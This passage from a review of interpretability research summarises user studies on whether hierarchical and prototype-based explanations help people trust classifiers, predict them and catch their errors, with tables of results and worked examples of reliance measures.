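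On film reviews, students did significantly better with ACD than with two of the other methods, but not significantly better than with CD. On digits, the methods performed similarly. On ImageNet, students beat chance only with ACD, but its lead over the other methods was merely suggestive, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.15. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the methods were equally good, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. Each method received only 33 answers per dataset, so the study could have missed a real benefit, but it does not establish that the hierarchy itself helped anyone find the better network.

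The results for trust were much clearer. Students ranked four explanations of a prediction by how much each made them trust the model. On ImageNet, ACD's average rank was 3.5, where 4 is the best. ACD ranked significantly higher than every other method on both ImageNet and film reviews (p < 0.005), but significantly higher than only one on digits.

However, the students ranked explanations only of correct predictions by the more accurate network, and the instructions told them that the results came "only from the good model". Trust was therefore always appropriate, and the rankings cannot show whether ACD would have made students trust a wrong prediction less. Some ACD explanations also had an extra row of pictures, so students may have been able to tell which method was new.

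### A test with a right answer

In *Reasoning with trees*, a later study of hierarchies of image regions, Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2024) asked people to find a fault in the model rather than rate their trust in it. They trained three networks to tell cats from dogs on deliberately biased pictures. In one training set, every cat was on a cushion, so the network could learn to look for the cushion. They then showed 34 volunteers the regions that each explanation method highlighted in five pictures, and asked what those regions referred to.

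Their method divides a picture into regions within regions and measures what happens when it hides each one. One version measures the change in the network's output for that picture. Another ranks pictures by how strongly the network assigns them to a class, and measures how far the picture moves in the ranking. The table shows how many volunteers named the planted bias, with counts worked out from the published percentages:

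| Explanation | Cats on cushions | Dogs with grids | Cats with humans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy, change in ranking | 6 of 32 | 15 of 32 | 12 of 33 | 33 of 97 |
| Hierarchy, change in output | 1 of 34 | 13 of 33 | 4 of 33 | 18 of 100 |
| Change in output, no hierarchy | 2 of 34 | 0 of 34 | 11 of 34 | 13 of 102 |
| LIME, a common method based on image regions | 2 of 34 | 2 of 34 | 12 of 34 | 16 of 102 |
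| Grad-CAM | 0 of 34 | 0 of 34 | 4 of 34 | 4 of 102 |

The hierarchy with the ranking measure did best overall, and no method without a hierarchy got more than 17 correct answers in total. The hierarchy's advantage was its consistency across the three biases. On each individual bias, the best method without a hierarchy did about as well, with 5, 15 and 12 correct answers.

The closest comparison with and without a hierarchy is between the two rows that use the change in output as the measure. Adding the hierarchy helped greatly with the grids but made the humans harder to identify. Changing the measure while keeping the hierarchy raised the total from 18 to 33, a larger gain than adding the hierarchy did. Even with the best explanation, about two thirds of the answers did not name the bias.

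## Whether the steps help people tell right predictions from wrong ones

Wan and colleagues reported how often people followed the NBDT overall, but did not give separate figures for its right and wrong predictions. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) collected both figures for four kinds of explanation, including one from the ProtoTree, the decision tree that checks whether a picture contains parts resembling its stored patches.

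Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 50 people in each. The ProtoTree studies used pictures from CUB, the dataset of 200 bird species. The species names were hidden so that people had to rely on the explanations rather than their knowledge of birds. Other groups saw Grad-CAM saliency maps, similar maps from BagNet (a network that adds up evidence from small regions of a picture), or patches from ProtoPNet. Like ProtoTree, ProtoPNet compares pictures with stored patches, but it adds up the similarities for each species instead of following a path through a tree.

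### Belief in right and wrong predictions

In one task, people saw a prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that it was correct. The table shows the share of bird predictions that they believed:

| Explanation | Believed when right | Believed when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
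| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |

People believed the ProtoTree's wrong predictions almost as often as its right ones. Each rate has a margin of error of nearly 10 points, so the small difference could easily be due to chance.

Kim and colleagues use the term confirmation bias for people's tendency to believe a prediction that comes with an explanation. Some of this trust is reasonable, because a classifier worth using is right more often than it is wrong. But people's belief in the ProtoTree's predictions barely depended on whether they were right, so their judgement was nearly useless for telling right predictions from wrong ones. The ProtoTree's published accuracy on these birds is about 82%, so someone who accepted every prediction would be right 82% of the time. Someone who accepted predictions at the rates in the table would make the right choice only 61% of the time (0.82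 × 66.0% + 0.18 × 37.2%), mostly because they would reject a third of the correct predictions. Real users would probably know the model's accuracy and reject fewer.

ProtoPNet, which uses the same kind of evidence without a tree, did much better than ProtoTree. The tree may not be the cause, because the two models also differ in other ways, including which patches they learn and how many a person sees. One possible reason for the gap is that many steps in a ProtoTree depend on a patch being absent, which may be harder to check than a claimed resemblance.

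This task asked people to rate how similar each patch was to the picture, and ignored the order of the steps. Kim and colleagues therefore ran another version, in which people marked the first step they disagreed with. This is close to how supporters of hierarchical classifiers imagine people using them, by reading down the path and finding where it goes wrong. People scored 52.8%, and guessing would give 50%. With 50 participants, the true average could be anywhere from about 47% to 58%, so the result is consistent with a small benefit but not a large one.

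The participants did understand decision trees. When Kim and colleagues gave them a simple example and asked whether its predictions were correct, they answered 86.5% of the questions correctly. They had difficulty with the patches, where the correlation between people's similarity ratings and the model's was 0.06 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Someone who can't see the resemblance the model relies on can't tell a bad step from a good one.

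### Choosing the right answer from four

In the main task, people had to pick the correct answer from four. With the other explanations, each answer came with its own map or patches. The full ProtoTree has 511 inner nodes and up to ten steps, and people in pilot studies found it overwhelming. Kim and colleagues therefore showed all but the last two of the tree's decisions for a picture and left those two to the participants. For each, people judged whether a patch was present in the picture, and their two answers led to one of four species.

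On pictures that the models had classified correctly, people picked the right answer 71.2% of the time with Grad-CAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with the ProtoTree. Guessing would give 25%. The ProtoTree's score is reliably above that, but reaching it doesn't take much skill. If the two decisions were independent and equally hard, people would have needed to agree with the tree on only about 58% of them, since 0.58 × 0.58 is about 0.34.

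The different layout makes it unsafe to compare the ProtoTree's score with Grad-CAM's. Grad-CAM's 71.2% is also less impressive than it looks, because when the model was wrong, people picked the correct answer from the four only 26.4% of the time, which is close to guessing. When asked which answer the model had chosen, they got 53.6% of these pictures right, so the maps were more useful for identifying the model's choice than the correct answer. Kim and colleagues did not report results on this task for the ProtoTree's wrong predictions.

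Participants still valued the explanations. On average across all the studies, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2% more accurate before they would choose it for a low-risk task such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate for a high-risk one such as driving. They rated their understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, and lowered this to 3.5 after seeing their scores.

### The objection that the questions misrepresent the models

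Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object that these experiments did not present patch-based models fairly. They make four main complaints:

- People had to give fine-grained ratings, which are unreliable when nobody has agreed what each rating means.
- The questions took for granted that each patch makes sense by itself.
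- Rectangles marked the patches, although the area the model responds to often has another shape and may lie in the background.
- The displays grouped patches by species and hid how strongly each one matched, which is not how many of these models reach an answer.

The last complaint hardly applies to the ProtoTree, because its patches belong to nodes rather than species. Davoodi and colleagues consider the HIVE tasks adequate for judging a ProtoTree's decision process, and they left the ProtoTree out of their own test of decision processes. They add that HIVE found the tree structure interpretable. That is true of the simple practice tree, but people could not reliably do better than guessing when they were shown the ProtoTree's paths.

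Their experiments avoided fine-grained ratings. People compared two examples at a time and chose one, both or neither, and an outline followed the area to which the model had responded most strongly. Davoodi and colleagues tested six patch-based models on birds, cars, and a small set of cats, dogs and their relatives:

| Model | Patch marks a sensible part | Patch resembles the matching region | People guess the model's answer |
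|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

People found most of the ProtoTree's patches sensible (first column), which supports the objection. But even with better outlines and simpler questions, people saw a resemblance between the ProtoTree's patch and the matching part of the picture only 35% of the time (second column), which confirms what Kim and colleagues found. If a path contained three such matches, each with an independent 35% chance of looking right, all three would look right on about one path in 23.

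Davoodi and colleagues explain how a model can be accurate when its matches look wrong. Pictures of the right category only have to lie closer to the patch than other pictures do, even if they don't resemble it. The team trained TesNet on seven categories with one patch for each, and it reached about 88% accuracy although its patches looked very unlike the regions they matched.

The high scores in the last column measure how well people could guess the model's answer. A person could score 96% without being able to tell which of the model's answers were wrong. People saw the ten patches that matched most strongly, each with a numbered category and a relative confidence, and guessed which number the model had chosen. They could often answer by finding the most common number, without looking at the picture. Davoodi and colleagues also kept only pictures for which the ten patches were enough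 to reproduce the model's answer, which for ProtoPool was 12% of its decisions on birds.

### Whether named steps would do better

A step called "animal" avoids the main problem with patches, because a person can compare the word directly with the picture. The ProtoTree results therefore don't establish how well people would judge an NBDT's predictions. The name can still be misleading, as when the NBDT's "vehicle" branch responded to seashores, but people would know what to check.

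The names of the intermediate steps also help less than they seem to, since most people who read "cat" already know that a cat is an animal. They help most when the label is unfamiliar. Suppose a classifier labels a picture of a lizard "dotterel". Someone who has never heard of a dotterel can't tell from the label alone that it is wrong, but can if the step before it is "bird". They could also have looked up "dotterel" in a dictionary and learned that it is a bird, so the benefit doesn't depend on the network having made the decision in steps.

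If the classifier mistakes one kind of sparrow for another, its earlier decisions, "bird" and "songbird", are correct and only the final one is wrong. Neither names nor image patches would let someone who doesn't know sparrows check that final decision. Kim and colleagues chose birds because non-experts find it hard to tell species apart. Their tasks fairly test this kind of error, but named steps might do better on broader errors that ordinary people can recognise.

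No published study seems to have tested named class decisions and reported separate figures for right and wrong predictions. The closest is the NBDT survey, where people tried to find the one wrong prediction among three and did only slightly better than guessing.

*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2025) did use decision trees with named conditions, in an experiment where 30 people directed a simulated car through a grid of streets. At each junction, a digital assistant suggested a turn and explained it with a decision tree, a sentence or a highlighted picture of the road. About 30% of the suggestions were the opposite of the best direction. The explanations for these suggestions contained a giveaway, such as a reference to the weather, and the participants had learned beforehand how to recognise bad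 explanations.

Silva and colleagues counted how often people accepted wrong suggestions, which they call inappropriate compliance. They also counted all mistakes, including rejecting good advice. People made fewer mistakes with sentences than with the other formats, and liked sentences significantly better than trees or highlighted pictures.

This evidence is only about the format of the explanations. The researchers wrote every explanation by hand, and the assistant found its routes with an ordinary search of the map, so none of the trees described how the assistant had reached a decision. But if people find a planted clue more easily in a sentence than in a tree, a diagram may be a poor way to present even the steps a classifier actually followed. Designers could put the same steps into a sentence without changing the classifier.

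Silva and colleagues also found that people did not always prefer the format they performed best with. In a second study, they compared ways of choosing a format for each person. People made fewer mistakes when the method balanced their preferences against their performance than when it followed their preferences alone.

### Preferring an explanation without predicting better

The robot study by Nigro and colleagues also used named steps, but for dialogue rather than image classification. Its 20 participants watched clips of the robot talking with two people and compared explanations derived from the staged and flat models. In 80 comparisons, they chose the staged explanation 45 times, the flat one 23 times, both 7 times and neither 5 times. This preference was statistically significant (p = 0.014).

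The ratings were less clear. According to the paper's abstract, people rated the staged explanations as more helpful, but the difference was not statistically significant. On a standard satisfaction scale, the staged explanations averaged 3.59 and the flat ones 3.34. On the researchers' own questions, the staged explanations averaged 4.28 and the flat ones 4.18.

Nigro and colleagues also tested understanding more directly. They paused clips just before the robot spoke and showed an explanation with the decision masked. People then guessed whom the robot would address and what kind of remark it would make. Their accuracy was about the same with staged explanations, flat ones and none. Each kind of explanation accompanied only 40 guesses, so the test could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. Nigro and colleagues suggest that the task was hard because several remarks were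 often plausible.

People may also have preferred the staged model's explanations because they were more detailed and gave more reasons. A language model, GPT-5.4, wrote the explanations from decision trees fitted to each model's predictions. It received one path through one tree for the flat model, but a path for every stage for the staged model. A comparison with flat explanations of equal length and detail would separate the effect of staging from the effect of detail.

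None of the tasks tested whether people could recognise a bad decision by the robot. Even if people had become clearly better at predicting the robot, that would not have established whether they could recognise its bad decisions, as the experiments on apartment prices show.

### Predicting a model without catching its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments on apartment prices, with 3,800 people in total. In the first, people guessed what price a model would predict for an apartment, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves.

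People who saw the two-feature formula were much better at guessing what the model would predict. They also said they were slightly more confident in the model than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. But they didn't follow its good predictions any more closely. They would have done better to copy the model, because people's adjustments made the estimates less accurate on average.

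People corrected the model's prices for the unusual apartments less when they could see its formula, even though the formula should have helped them catch the mistakes. It added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, which explains why the prices were far too high.

The other experiments looked for the reason:

| Experiment | People | What changed | Did people correct less when they saw a formula? |
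|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design, New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices closer to the US average | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before seeing the model | No |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People no longer guessed the model's prediction | Yes |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual rooms | No |

One suspected cause was anchoring, in which a number people have already given pulls their next estimate toward it. People who saw the formula could accurately guess the model's inflated price, and that guess was still on the screen when they made their own estimate. The effect remained when the last experiment removed the guess, so distraction by the extra information is the more likely cause. The results with the warning fit this explanation, but they don't measure attention directly.

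If a path of decisions has the same effect, the order of presentation matters. Users could name what they see in the picture before the classifier shows its label and path, as people in the third experiment did when they estimated the price first. The interface could also warn users when a picture is unlike the training data. These are only suggestions, because the experiments used one kind of formula and one subject area, and the researchers list decision trees among the things still to be tested.

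The third experiment also used a standard measure of reliance, the weight of advice:

weight = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is a person's first estimate, m is the model's prediction and u₂ is the person's final estimate. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of 0.5. The weight measures reliance better than the closeness of the final estimate to the prediction does, because a person who agreed with the model from the start has not relied on it. The weight was about the same for the visible two-feature formula and the hidden eight-feature one.

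As with agreement, researchers would have to compute the weight separately for accurate and inaccurate predictions to learn whether reliance was appropriate.

### What an explanation could be worth

When an explanation fails to help, it may have contained nothing useful, or people may have missed what it contained. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a way to tell these apart. They start by defining the decision: the possible actions, the possible states of the world and how likely each is, and a payoff for each action in each state. They then ask how well an ideal decision-maker would do with a given piece of information V, assuming that this person knows exactly how V relates to the truth:

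R(V) = average over V of the highest expected payoff of any action, given V

In an invented example, a user accepts or rejects 100 labels, 75 of them right, and gets one point for each correct choice. A user with no information about individual pictures does best by accepting every label, which scores 75. If the path contains a close decision for 30 of the pictures, and 20 of those 30 labels are wrong, an ideal user would reject the 30 and accept the other 70, of which 65 are right. This would score 20 + 65 = 85.

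The remaining scores in this table are also invented:

| What the ideal user sees | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the individual picture | 75 |
| Ordinary people's decisions, made without the path | 80 |
| The path | 85 |
| The path and those people's decisions | 88 |
| The picture | 95 |

For an ideal user, an explanation could add at most 95 − 75 = 20 points, a maximum that Guo and colleagues call the theoretic value. The path alone provides 10 of those points. Some of its information is already present in people's own decisions, so it can add only 88 − 80 = 8 points to them. An experiment then measures the behavioural value, which is the change in real people's scores when they get the explanation. If their scores rose from 80 to 82, they gained only 2 of the 8 possible points, and training or a clearer display might help. A clearer display would be pointless if the path added almost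 nothing to what people already knew.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed from the input and the prediction adds nothing for an ideal user who already has the input. Such explanations can help real people only because people don't extract all the information in what they see. The same applies to an NBDT, whose branch probabilities are all computed from the logits. The path can therefore be more helpful than the full list of logits only if it is easier for people to use.

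Guo and colleagues tried out the method by reanalysing two earlier experiments on text. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised their accuracy by 10 points, showing similar reviews raised it by 8, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. Because the margins of error overlap, much of the benefit of highlighting may not have depended on which words were highlighted.

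In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Most of these explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, so Guo and colleagues argue that researchers could have predicted the failure from a pilot without explanations. They made this argument after the results were known, and the method has not yet been shown to work on a new study. Applying it to pictures also requires sorting them into a limited number of groups, because every photograph is unique and a method that treated each one separately would appear to get every answer right. The estimated limit then depends partly on how the pictures are grouped.

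The behavioural value can mislead if a study reports it alone. If π is the model's accuracy, and an explanation raises the share of right predictions that people accept by Δa and the share of wrong ones by Δb, then the share of correct decisions changes by

πΔa − (1 − π)Δb

In the earlier example of a model that is right 75% of the time, people accepted both right and wrong predictions 20 percentage points more often, and their score rose by 10 points. The score would also rise by 10 points if an explanation cut acceptance of wrong predictions by 40 points and left acceptance of right ones unchanged, but only in this second case would the explanation have helped people recognise errors.
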